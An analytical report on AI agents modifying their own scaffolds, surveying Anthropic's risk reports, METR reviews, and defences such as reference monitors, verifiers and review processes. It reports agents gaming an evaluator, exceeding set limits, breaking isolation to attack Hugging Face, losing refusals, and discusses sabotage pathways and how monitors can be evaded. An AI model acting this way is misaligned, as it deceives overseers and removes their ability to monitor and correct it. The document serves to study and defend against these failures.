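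The EU Code deals with scaffold changes most directly, because it cites access to additional tools as an example of a change that may require a developer to update its risk assessment. However, the six-month rule concerns models on the market, and Pistillo treats it as an open question whether the AI Act covers internal deployment at all. One argument for coverage is that the Act applies to providers who put an AI system into service, which can include using it themselves. Another is that the Act can apply when people in the EU use a system's output.

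The main argument on the other side relies on the Act's exemptions. One covers systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Another covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. A company would struggle to claim the first exemption for a model that it also sells. It would have a better claim for a model used only for AI research inside the company, even though outsiders know least about such models. Pistillo notes that the Code lists the capability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, which hints that its drafters had internal deployment in mind.

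California's law is clearer. It requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. Its default interval of three months is the shortest fixed interval in the table. But the law lets developers decide what the assessment measures.

### How long an outside check takes

Anthropic's own experts write its risk reports, and the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually receive the report after that decision. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomed the new reports' greater transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

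Anthropic has invited reviews that its policy did not require, but they take time. METR began reviewing the February report on 6 March and published its findings on 8 May. The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR published reviews of two of the report's sections on 20 October and 5 November.

Access also varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but made no redactions.

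For its November review, METR had much more information, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Axios had reported in August that Anthropic was seeing signs of acceleration in its models' ability to automate research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So even well-informed reviewers could not say with confidence, more than three months later, whether the models had crossed that threshold. When the margin is that uncertain, a scaffold gain of a few points could matter.

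Outside checks of how companies use AI internally are still rare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) recommends periodic third-party assessments across the industry, and acknowledges that METR's own pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

Periodic assessments would still leave gaps. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law also provide for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside AI companies with access similar to employees'. Anthropic, which Amodei leads, has begun working with some. An embedded evaluator could learn of an improvement loop while it was running. Amodei's outline for legislation also includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. Such a limit would restrict *G* directly, but only if it counted gains from scaffolds as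 well as from new models.

Amodei published the essay on 30 November 2026. In it, he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A pause on release does not by itself restrict what a company's agents do internally. It also delays public use of the new models, and months of such use helped METR judge Opus 4.6.

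## Can a model's changes to its scaffold weaken oversight?

A model's changes to its scaffold can weaken oversight even if the model doesn't intend them to. Agents that changed themselves or their surroundings have defeated a detector, lost a trained refusal and got past the isolation their developer had set up between agents. Each case can be explained by the agent trying to finish a task or get a higher score. No public case shows a frontier model deliberately editing its own scaffold to make itself harder to monitor or restrain.

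An edit can weaken oversight for three reasons. A check may slow the agent down, so removing it helps with the task. A flawed evaluator may give a higher score to a version with less oversight, even though that version's work is no better. Or the model may be steering, which means choosing edits for an aim other than the one its developer assigned.

### One edit, three causes

An agent might edit its scaffold so that the log keeps only the last 20 lines of each command's output instead of all of it.

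The agent may have shortened the logs to save context. If it reads the old logs at the start of each session, they fill much of its context window and leave less room for the job. In that case, reviewers lose part of their record only as a side effect.

The same edit could exploit the score. If the evaluator reads the log and takes off points for every error message, a log that leaves some out will raise the score even if the agent makes as many errors as before. The model may not have noticed this. If the loop tries enough edits, one that exploits the flaw can turn up by chance, and the gate will keep it.

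Finally, the model may want reviewers to see less of its work. It can still explain, truthfully, that the edit saves context.

The code is the same in all three cases, and reviewers lose the same information. Developers can learn more by changing the conditions than by reading the explanation for the edit. If they give the model plenty of context, it no longer needs to save space. If they stop the evaluator from reading the log, the model can't use the edit to game its score. A model that still proposes shorter logs after both changes deserves a closer look, although it may only be copying a practice from other software.

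The definition of misalignment in Anthropic's August report has the same problem. As thezvi quotes it, a computation inside the model is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The computation doesn't have to be observable. Two models could therefore make identical log edits, only one of which was misaligned, and a person reading the code could not tell which.

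The cause still affects which checks are weakened and whether reversing the edit ends the problem. A model that weakens oversight by accident affects whichever checks are in the way of its changes. If the model is improving the scaffold against a flawed score, it could weaken whatever the evaluator reads. A model that deliberately weakens oversight would choose the check that matters most, and might try something else after people reversed its first edit.

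Accidents alone could badly weaken oversight over a long series of edits. If each accepted edit had an independent 2% chance of weakening a check and nobody reviewed the edits, the chance that at least one of 100 edits weakened a check would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The 2% is invented, but an acceptance test that counts only passed tasks does nothing to keep the real rate low.

### Safeguards lost during ordinary work

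The clearest example of an accidental loss involves a model's weights instead of its scaffold. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, describes a system in which one copy of an open-weights model ran a coding agent. Another copy ran an application that translated plain-language requests into kelp, a query language Irregular had made up. At first, the application got none of the test queries right.

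The researchers told the coding agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly, without mentioning training. The agent could access the application's code, tests, training tools and model weights, and could deploy a new version of the model. It decided that the model was the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. The agent and the application loaded the same weights, so the agent had also replaced the model that would run its own future sessions.

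Irregular showed that this kind of update can remove a refusal the model had learned. It can also make the model absorb sensitive information that it can later reproduce without access to the original source. These changes affected every service and agent that used the shared model, though neither would have helped with kelp.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application had an obvious fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. Irregular set up conditions that favoured this result: the application failed at everything, and the agent had all it needed to retrain the model. The experiments show that an agent can remove a safeguard by fine-tuning, but not how often this would happen in an ordinary company.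 Most agents have no access to their own weights, but an agent in an improvement loop has access to its scaffold by design.

Safety can also decline while the weights stay fixed. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents before and after they changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow. After one coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, accumulated a memory of its earlier work, its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of requests on which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so it still failed to produce such code for more than half of the requests that it stopped refusing. The model itself was the same, so the large fall in refusals came from what the scaffold put in its context.

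*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examined agents that learn unsafe shortcuts from their memory, or that build insecure tools and then keep using them. It concludes that both problems persist at "non-negligible levels" and that safety reminders in the prompt provide only superficial protection. A self-improving agent can often also delete these reminders.

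Anthropic's security incidents suggest why an agent might remove a check that is in its way. Three of them were the break-ins during misconfigured tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that allowed it to go online. Anthropic blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. None of these incidents involved scaffold edits, but an agent with the same faults could easily persuade itself that a slow permission check was unnecessary.

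### When the score rewards less oversight

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the best-known example of a self-editing agent that defeated a safeguard. Its agents sometimes falsely claimed to have used a tool, for example by reporting the results of tests they had never run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a metric to catch these false reports and asked the system to reduce them. One version earned a perfect score by interfering with what the metric relied on, although its instructions told it not to, and the false reports continued. The researchers could trace the change through the system's archive.

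This case resembles the log example because the edit broke the tool people were using to monitor the agent. It also shows why a safety score is a poor safeguard if the agent can alter the evidence behind it. Adding "fewer false reports" to the goals of an improvement loop rewards the agent equally for making fewer false reports and for stopping the metric from detecting them.

In another case, an agent in a developer's experiment wrote task answers into its own scaffold and raised its own reasoning budget against instructions. Storing the answers plainly exploited the score, since it would not help with any new task. The larger budget is harder to classify. More reasoning may well have improved the agent's work, but the agent removed a limit that a person had set. One experiment can't show how common either behaviour is.

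Simpler kinds of cheating are common. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks, often in elaborate ways. In an episode about METR's findings, Robert Wiblin attributes this to training that rewards models for convincing people, by any means, that they have solved a problem. If he is right, the same tendency would affect scaffold edits, because edits are also kept when they convince an evaluator.

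In the largest case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability in July 2026. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked.

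By setting up a message board, the agents in effect gave themselves a shared memory that OpenAI had not provided. Memory is part of a scaffold, so this was a change to their scaffold, though a different kind from rewriting its code. It also removed a safeguard, because isolation limits how far one agent's mistake or bad idea can spread.

### Edits that strengthened safeguards

Self-improvement can also add safeguards. In Evo-Bench, where models edited the scaffold of a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol added code that removes passwords and other credentials from text, and a guard on sending emails. Both would be useful in a real company, because leaked credentials can give outsiders access to its systems and an email sent to the wrong person can't be recalled.

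The researchers measured task scores, so these edits are weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is inclined toward safety. Some of the tasks involved handling email, and a guard may have prevented mistakes that lowered the score. The edits do show that oversight and performance need not conflict, since an ordinary improvement loop can favor adding a check when careless actions lower the score.

The credential edit also complicates the log example because it keeps text out of the agent's records. A reviewer who treated every loss of information as a warning sign would object to it, so a good reviewer would have to ask whether the missing text was needed to understand what the agent did.

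Other evidence suggests that self-directed changes don't always make an agent less safe. Liu and colleagues monitored agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could pick up ideas from each other's posts. The agents' safety performance did not appear to decline. This is only weak evidence about improvement loops, because the agents were mostly exposed to conversation and had no test score to raise.

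### Has a model deliberately steered its scaffold?

Public evidence does not show that a model has steered its scaffold toward weaker oversight. Establishing that would require showing that a model kept choosing edits that weakened oversight when they improved neither its work nor its score, or that it chose them for a hidden reason. None of the cases above meets this standard. The Darwin Gödel Machine's edit raised a score, Irregular's agent was fixing an application, and the OpenAI agents were probably studying a scorer.

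Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April report on Claude Mythos Preview, mentions "active obfuscation in rare cases" by earlier versions of the model. When blocked during training, the model sometimes gave itself more access to the environment it was running in. But Anthropic found no clear cases of deception or very surprising actions that were not aimed roughly at solving the task, and no sign of an unexpected, consistent goal.

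This absence of evidence is somewhat reassuring, because a model that often tried to weaken its own oversight would probably make mistakes, and current models seem to have trouble keeping secrets reliably. It would be more reassuring if the harm were easier to see, but a successful attempt would look like an edit to save context. MiniMax also released no edit history for its hundred-round experiment, so outsiders could not have found such an attempt there even if one had occurred.

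### Where self-editing fits among Anthropic's sabotage pathways

Anthropic calls this kind of danger sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026 about Claude Opus 4.6, considered eight pathways. The April report kept six, leaving out the two that involve other organisations (sabotage of research at other AI developers and of decisions in major governments) because Mythos Preview was not on general release. The August report returned to eight.

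For each of the six pathways, the April report gives reasons to think the risk is small and rates how much each reason helps. Anthropic rates none of these reasons above moderate.

| Pathway | Reasons rated moderate | Reasons rated weak |
|---|---|---|
| Doing many pieces of safety research badly on purpose | The model probably has no inclination to; people check its work | Monitoring; training that rewards good work on similar tasks |
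| Undermining safety research through a few chosen actions | No inclination; monitoring | People do not fully trust its work |
| Leaving backdoors in code for future misaligned models | No inclination; monitoring; other security tools | None |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | No inclination | Data review and monitoring; better defences later |
| Copying weights to outside computers and operating there | No inclination; limited harm if it succeeded | Monitoring; security and blocking |
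| Running a persistent, unmonitored copy inside the company | It probably would not use the copy for harm | No inclination to start one; monitoring; checks on computer use |

An edited scaffold could contribute to several of these pathways, although self-editing is not on the list. The closest pathway is the last one, which covers a copy of the model that runs with reduced safeguards for more than a few days. An unnoticed scaffold edit that switched off monitoring would have much the same effect without starting a new copy. The main reason for reassurance about this pathway is that the model probably wouldn't use its freedom to do harm. A developer cannot assume this about an untrusted model, and the other reasons for reassurance are weak.

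Anthropic also says it has limited confidence that a model would never start such a copy, since doing so could help with a task, for instance by getting around a permission or a usage limit. Anthropic already considers it plausible that a model would commit a serious breach for this ordinary kind of reason, where a check slows its work.

The backdoor pathway has better protection, partly because people review security-related code more consistently than code for early research. Whether a scaffold gets that more consistent review depends on how the company classifies it. An experimental scaffold could start as early research and later become a tool that much of the company uses.

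In discussing training data, the April report considers one specific scaffold edit, in which a model could put malicious instructions into the system prompt of a widely used internal tool. Anthropic treats this as covered by monitoring, code review and the other safeguards for the earlier pathways.

Anthropic's analysis includes harm that a misaligned action causes as a side effect, but excludes "honest mistakes". An agent that recklessly removed a permission check to finish a job would probably be included, while one that shortened a log without realising that reviewers needed it would not. Thezvi objects to this narrow scope because much of the harm in the events that led to the Hugging Face attack was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's training process. He also relays Soares's point that an AI with no bad aims can still create a misaligned system through carelessness, for example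 by starting sub-agents sloppily. That would apply to an agent rewriting the scaffold for its next session.

The larger disagreement is over whether the August report's threat modelling is sufficient, as the report claims. Thezvi considers its eight pathways useful, but doesn't accept that ruling them out rules out other dangers, since a company has already thought about how to stop the dangers it lists. Scaffold self-editing supports his view a little, because it is a fairly obvious danger that the list of pathways covers only indirectly.

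### Why Anthropic's rating rose to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 in February as very low but not negligible, and the risk from Mythos Preview in April as very low but higher than for earlier models. Axios reported that in August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

The April rating was higher even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far. The model was much more capable and worked with less supervision, so its remaining faults could do more damage. Anthropic divides the risk into the chance that a model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. It estimates the first from tests of the model's behaviour and the second from its monitoring and security.

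A scaffold change may raise both the chance that a model attempts something harmful, by giving it new instructions and tools, and the chance that the attempt succeeds, by leaving out a check. If both chances doubled, the risk would be four times as large. Anthropic recognises the first effect. After testing Mythos Preview on real internal work, it thinks that most of the remaining risk of an unseen behaviour comes from changes in how staff use the model, such as "extensive use of some as-yet-unused internal scaffold". When a model repeatedly improves its own scaffold, every round produces scaffolds that staff have not yet used.

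The other half of the case has a similar weakness. Anthropic knows its monitors have gaps, but doubts that Mythos Preview could exploit them, because the model knows little about the monitors and gets no feedback from them. An improvement loop works by giving a model feedback, so this reasoning would hold inside one only if the records the model studies contained nothing about the monitors. Anthropic also relies on people to review important work before trusting it, and a loop with no review between rounds would remove that check.

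By August, Anthropic's argument depended heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. He thinks the claim is probably true for now. He also reports that Anthropic's claims together implied a very low risk, but that it rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain of them. He agrees with that rating.

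Part of the August argument is that a model would need to think about sabotage so much, or try it so often, that monitoring would catch it at least once. Thezvi doubts that a serious attempt would look different from the minor misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. Scaffold edits make this problem worse because one accepted edit affects every later session, so the model would not need to try again. But the edit also stays in the files, where a reviewer has many chances to find it.

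### What METR concluded

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic's overall rating for Opus 4.6. It also agrees that five of the eight pathways contribute little risk, and mostly agrees with Anthropic about the other three: bad work on safety research, poisoned training data and sabotage inside governments.

METR was less satisfied with the reasoning. Its two major objections were that Anthropic had offered little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, and that the company's alignment tests might not have been sensitive enough. The second objection is partly about evaluation awareness, when a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested that there might be more. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able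 to hide misaligned goals from such tests, but METR recorded its own view as "uncertain".

That claim matters for steering, and the evidence about it is mixed. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6, when explicitly told to, was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. METR expected that further training could improve its performance. But Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. The experiments also tested whether the model could act covertly when instructed, and a model that can do so may never do it unprompted.

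METR also doubted that good behaviour by Opus 4.5 was strong evidence about Opus 4.6, because their scale and training differed too much. A scaffold edit doesn't change the model's scale or training, so an agent's record under its old scaffold should predict its behaviour under the new one better than an old model's record predicts its successor's. The agent's record is still limited evidence, because one agent's refusals fell after it built up its memory.

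METR's confidence again depended partly on the public's use of Opus 4.6, but the public doesn't use a scaffold that a model writes for itself inside a company. The company has only its own records, which outside reviewers may not see. For example, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to review the August report before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators. They could therefore assess the report's argument but could not check for themselves whether the logs behind it were complete.

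## What can keep a harmful change from being adopted?

A developer can prevent the model from changing the parts of the system that oversight depends on, and it can review edits to everything else before using them. Restricting access is more reliable because it works even if nobody notices that an edit is harmful. But it stops only the harms that a developer can specify in advance as limits on access, such as deleting a log. Reviewers have to catch the rest, and the way AI companies review agents' code makes that difficult.

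### A check that the agent cannot alter

Computer security has an old standard for this kind of protection, the reference monitor. James Anderson described it in a 1972 report for the US Air Force as a mechanism that decides whether a program may use a file, a device or another resource. It must check every request, the programs it restricts must be unable to change it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

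The developer of the coding agent that is debugging a training script may want to stop it from writing outside the project folder. The developer could add a few lines to the agent's own Python file that refuse any command meant to do this. These lines are easy to verify, but the agent can edit them. They also check only the text of a command, and a command can start a program that writes files itself. The developer would do better to have the operating system enforce the limit, through an account whose permissions the agent can't change. Every file write goes through the operating system, so the limit holds whatever the agent does to its scaffold.

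Real products can break the rule that the check must always run. GitLab, which sells a platform for software development, runs its coding agents in a sandbox that limits their access to files and the network. If the sandbox can't start, for example because the job lacks the necessary privileges, the agent runs without it by default and the job log shows a warning. GitLab has added a setting that makes the job fail instead. Even with that setting, GitLab can't guarantee isolation for a project that supplies its own set-up script, because the script can determine which sandbox program the job uses. A developer should therefore protect the set-up script as part of the check.

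Some companies now sell checks that sit outside the scaffold. Greenlight, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers as a preview, blocks every tool and network destination that a customer hasn't allowed. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model drafts the rules, a logic program checks them for conflicts, and people approve them after seeing which recorded actions they would have blocked. Greenlight can also propose new rules based on the agent's recent activity. If people approve these proposals routinely, the rules could gradually come to permit whatever the agent has been doing.

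### What the coding agent may edit

A self-improving agent's evaluator, logs, permissions and release process should all be protected from changes by the agent. The agent can still use some of them. For instance, it needs to see its failures in the logs to learn from them, but it doesn't need write access to the logs.

| Part | What the model may do | What the developer keeps out of reach |
|---|---|---|
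| Evaluator | See scores and failures on the tasks it may study | Test files, scoring code and held-out tasks |
| Logs | Read copies of its own runs | The program that records them and the stored originals |
| Permissions and sandbox | See its limits and ask for more access | The rules and the account that enforces them |
| Release process | Submit a new version | The decision to adopt it, and the power to restore an old one |
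| Instructions, notes and retry rules | Edit freely | Nothing, though people still review the changes |
| Tools | Write new ones | Any access that the agent doesn't already have |
| History compaction | Change when and how to summarise | The full history, which stays in the log |

The last row addresses a problem that arises when the same code shortens the conversation and stores the record. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold built at Amazon that separates the two. L3M keeps a log that only the scaffold can add to, and uses it to work out what to show the model. When L3M shortens the conversation, the model sees a summary in place of the old messages, but the log still contains the originals.

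L3M also ties a person's approval to the exact text they read. An agent may edit a build file (a list of commands for assembling a program), but the file can't run until a person approves it. L3M stores the approval as a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so any later edit cancels the approval. A developer could approve scaffolds in the same way. This would have exposed the untested merges in Self-Harness, because a merged scaffold has a different hash from each version that the gate tested.

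### Rules that a program can prove

With fixed permissions, the developer decides in advance what an agent may access. A more flexible approach is to let the agent write new control code and have a program check each piece before it runs. *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF* (Wang and Akella, 2026) describes ext, a scaffold built at the University of Texas at Austin that works this way. The agent writes policies for its own execution, and a verifier admits a policy only after proving that it satisfies the specified rules.

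Wang and Akella argue that coding agents such as Claude Code rely too much on fixed settings, including when to compact the history and how much reasoning to use. An agent knows more about its current task than the developers did when they chose those settings. In their opening demonstration, Claude Opus 5.5 built a social-network server similar to Mastodon with a context budget of 100,000 tokens, once with Claude Code's ordinary compaction and once with ext's. According to them, the timing of compaction decides whether the build finishes. But they ran each set-up only once, so the result could be partly luck.

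The design takes its name and main idea from eBPF, a Linux feature that lets people load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake could crash the whole machine. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which presents a system that uses eBPF to track what agents do with files, explains that a verifier first analyses each program. The verifier rejects the program unless it can establish, among other things, that the program's control flow is bounded and its memory use is valid.

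The verifier must also reject some harmless programs. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A verifier gets around this by accepting only programs simple enough to analyse. An agent that writes policies under such a verifier can't use some good ideas because it can't express them in a form the verifier can prove safe.

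Rules of this kind work well for limiting what a program can do. For a compaction policy, a developer could require that it finish within a fixed number of steps, read only the conversation, never use the network and leave the log unchanged. L3M enforces similar limits on tools that agents write for themselves. Each tool must declare which kinds of access it uses, and it can get only those that the agent already has. For example, a tool that downloads web pages can reach only the sites on the agent's approved list. Eisenach and colleagues also prove that when an agent starts another agent, the new one never receives more authority than its parent.

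Checking a compaction policy against access rules cannot show that it keeps the information the agent needs. GPT-5.6 Luna cut so much of its history that it lost users' requests, and an access rule would not have forbidden this. Eisenach and colleagues make the same distinction in their theorems about L3M, which cover what a tool call can do but not whether the model should have made the call or whether a patch is correct. An edit's purpose is even harder to capture in a rule, so a verifier that can prove a policy never touches the log still cannot prove that the model wrote the policy for a good reason.

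The proofs also depend on software that nobody has proved correct. L3M relies on the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code, as well as on a compiler, Git and several other programs. Its own checks may be small enough to verify, but the whole system that enforces them is too large. Eisenach and colleagues also prove properties only of individual checks, and argue informally that the checks work together. These limits are reasonable for a research system, but they mean that "proved safe" describes a few specific properties and doesn't show that the rest of the system is safe.

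### How AI companies review agents' code

Every edit that passes the access rules must still be adopted or rejected. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines how such decisions could go wrong when a company uses AI coding agents internally. Of the paper's four authors, one is at the University of Oxford, one is at the non-profit SaferAI, and two are independent researchers.

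They had no access to any company, so they put together a typical AI developer from public documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from laws. They then applied three methods from systems safety, a field that studies how accidents can happen even when every part of a system works:

- **STECA** looks for gaps in a planned system of control, such as a decision that nobody has the job of making.
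- **STPA** maps who controls what, and asks how an instruction could cause harm by being wrong, missing or late.
- **FRAM** asks how normal variation in everyday work could add up to a dangerous result.

The STECA analysis found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in the published plans. The plans describe sandboxes and lists of allowed commands in some detail, but don't identify who updates the rules behind them. They name someone who can expand the use of a model before an audit, but nobody who can reduce it again. Someone may do these jobs without being named in the plans. If nobody does, a sandbox could keep enforcing a rule that no longer makes sense.

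**Monitoring results can arrive too late.** OpenAI reported in March 2026 that an AI monitor covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor sessions after they end, so a reviewer may merge the agent's code before the monitor's risk score arrives. In one scenario in the STPA analysis, the company's safety team orders an agent to stop only after it has done harm, either because the warning reached them late or because their own procedure took too long.

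An improvement loop could wait for the monitor before adopting each change. Adding 30 minutes to each round of editing in *Agentic Harness Engineering* would have made the process about 16% slower, which seems a small delay. Waiting for a person would take much longer. At the speed of that experiment, a single loop produces about 50 new scaffolds a week, while the human reviewers in Anthropic's monitoring system read roughly 30 summaries a week in April, when Anthropic described the system. An agent like Live-SWE-Agent can't wait because it edits its tools mid-task.

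**Reviewers rely on the agent's own explanation.** An agent usually submits its code with an explanation of what the code does and why. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this explanation shapes what reviewers expect, so they check whether the code matches the stated aim instead of working out independently what it does. They think this would affect careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. This matters a lot for edits like the shortened log, because the innocent explanation for such an edit may be true.

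A company could show reviewers the code first and reveal the model's explanation only after they have written down what they think the edit changes. This would take longer, but a mismatch between the two accounts would be useful evidence.

**A company's standards for oversight can slip over time.** It may grant exceptions to its permission rules, drop alerts that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while agents submit more code. Each decision may be reasonable, but they all reduce oversight in response to the same pressures. The safeguards then weaken together, so one is less likely to catch what another misses.

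The agent's own work can shift the standard too. People merge the code, tests and documentation it writes. The agent reads these when it starts its next task, and reviewers use them to judge what looks unusual. A consistent blind spot in the agent may therefore end up in the tests that should have revealed it. A self-improving agent goes through this cycle faster, since each new scaffold is the starting point for the next. Suppose each of 50 edits removes 3% of the detail still recorded in the log. No single edit would look alarming, but only about 22% of the original detail would remain. To notice the loss, reviewers would have to compare the latest scaffold with the last one they examined thoroughly, as well as with the previous version.

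Carlucci and colleagues also describe what happens when a company switches to a new model while its monitors are still calibrated to the old one. A large scaffold edit could create the same mismatch without a new model.

These findings are plausible warnings, but the paper doesn't show that any company has these problems. Carlucci and colleagues studied how companies describe their work, which may differ from how people do it. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, which they treat as candidates for companies to check. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the safeguards, so their analysis may be too optimistic for an untrusted model.

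### Can reading the code clear a scaffold?

Reviewers may miss a harmful change even if they read the source code perfectly. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into a form that the machine can run. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that he had altered to recognise the Unix login program and add a secret password to it. Anyone who read the login program's source would find nothing wrong, because the compiler added the password during translation.

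Someone reading the compiler's source code might find the alteration, so Thompson added a second one. Whenever the compiler compiled a new copy of itself, it put both alterations into the copy. He could then delete them from the source, which left the source code of both programs clean, but every new compiler still contained the alterations. Reading source code therefore can't show that a program is safe if an untrusted tool built it.

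David Wheeler developed a remedy, which he set out fully in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. Call the suspect compiler *A* and its source code *s*, and suppose that *A* is supposed to be the result of compiling *s* with *A* itself. Take an independent compiler, *T*, and follow these steps:

1. Use *T* to compile *s*. The result, *A*₁, should behave like *A*, although its machine code will differ because a different compiler produced it.
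2. Use *A*₁ to compile *s* again. Call the result *A*₂.
3. Compare *A*₂ with *A*, bit by bit.

If *A* was faithfully built from *s*, then *A*₁ and *A* are two versions of the same program, so they should produce identical output from the same source, and *A*₂ will match *A*. If *A* contains a hidden alteration that *T* lacks, *A*₂ and *A* will differ. The test requires that the compiler always produce the same output from the same input, and that *T* not contain a matching alteration. Passing the test shows only that *A* corresponds to *s*, so someone still has to read *s*.

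Thompson's problem is less severe for most scaffolds because they consist largely of instructions and code in languages such as Python, and reviewers can read the same text that the agent will use. As long as the agent didn't supply the software that runs the code, there is little room for a hidden difference between what reviewers read and what runs. Some companies package a scaffold into a single file or disk image before using it, and Wheeler's idea works well in those cases. The company can rebuild the package from the reviewed source, on a machine that the agent can't reach, and check that the two packages match.

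The danger is greater, and closer to Thompson's case, when reviewers use tools that the agent wrote. If the agent built the program that displays changes, runs the tests or summarises the logs, reviewers see only what that program shows them. The solution is to review edits with software from another source.

Thompson's argument also applies to the model. People can read every line of a scaffold and still not know what the agent will do, because much of its behaviour depends on the model's weights, which nobody can read. If reviewers remove a bad edit, the same model may propose it again, much as Thompson's compiler restored its alterations. But the model would have to propose it in text that reviewers can see, which gives them another chance to catch it.

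Wheeler's remedy doesn't help here. Two models given the same request will write different programs, as two good programmers would, so a difference between their edits doesn't show that either is harmful. The nearest equivalent is to run the edited scaffold with a second model that the company trusts more. If the logs are also incomplete with that model, the scaffold is at fault. If they are complete, the company knows more about the scaffold but still little about the model that wrote it.

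### Predictions, small edits and second reviewers

Several designs try to make edits easier to review. In one, the model predicts the effects of each edit, as in the audit records of Self-Harness. A prediction is more useful than a general explanation because a program can compare it with the test results. But the model in *Agentic Harness Engineering* failed to foresee most of the tasks that its edits broke. If an honest model is that bad at predicting failures, a failure that a model didn't predict is almost no evidence about that model's intentions.

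The model's predictions about an edit would be more informative if they covered its effects on oversight. The company could require the model to list every log entry, permission and stop condition that the edit affects, and a program could compare that list with the files that changed and the records the new version produces. An omission would still usually be an honest mistake, but reviewers would know where to look.

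Small edits are easier to read and to connect to a change in the agent's behaviour, and they don't seem to require giving up performance. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessFix, a system that traces each failure to a particular part of the scaffold, chooses from a list of standard repairs and writes a patch limited to that problem. A separate agent checks that the patch stays within its intended scope. On four benchmarks, HarnessFix improved performance by 6.3% to 18.4% over the original scaffolds, more than the self-improvement methods it was compared with.

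Limiting which parts of the scaffold an edit may change is better than limiting the edit's length. A single changed word in a permission rule can matter more than 300 lines of a new search tool, and many small edits can add up to a large change. HarnessFix uses a language model to judge whether a patch stays in scope. For an untrusted model, an ordinary program should do at least part of that check, since it can determine exactly which files changed.

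A company can also have a different model review each edit. In L3M, a reviewing model examines actions that the system can't undo or confine in advance. By default, the reviewer is a smaller model than the agent's, if the company has set one up, and it can't use any tools. The agent and the reviewer can exchange arguments for a limited number of turns. If they still disagree, a person decides. If the reviewer doesn't give a clear verdict, L3M treats the action as risky. Eisenach and colleagues don't count this review as a firm barrier, partly because the reviewer sees the agent's reasons, which can leave out something important.

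A second reviewer helps more when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful edits, together they miss 4% when their mistakes are independent, but 20% when they miss the same edits. Another copy of the agent's model is likely to share its blind spots, and if the model is untrusted, so is the copy. A smaller model that the company trusts more avoids this problem but may not understand a complicated edit.

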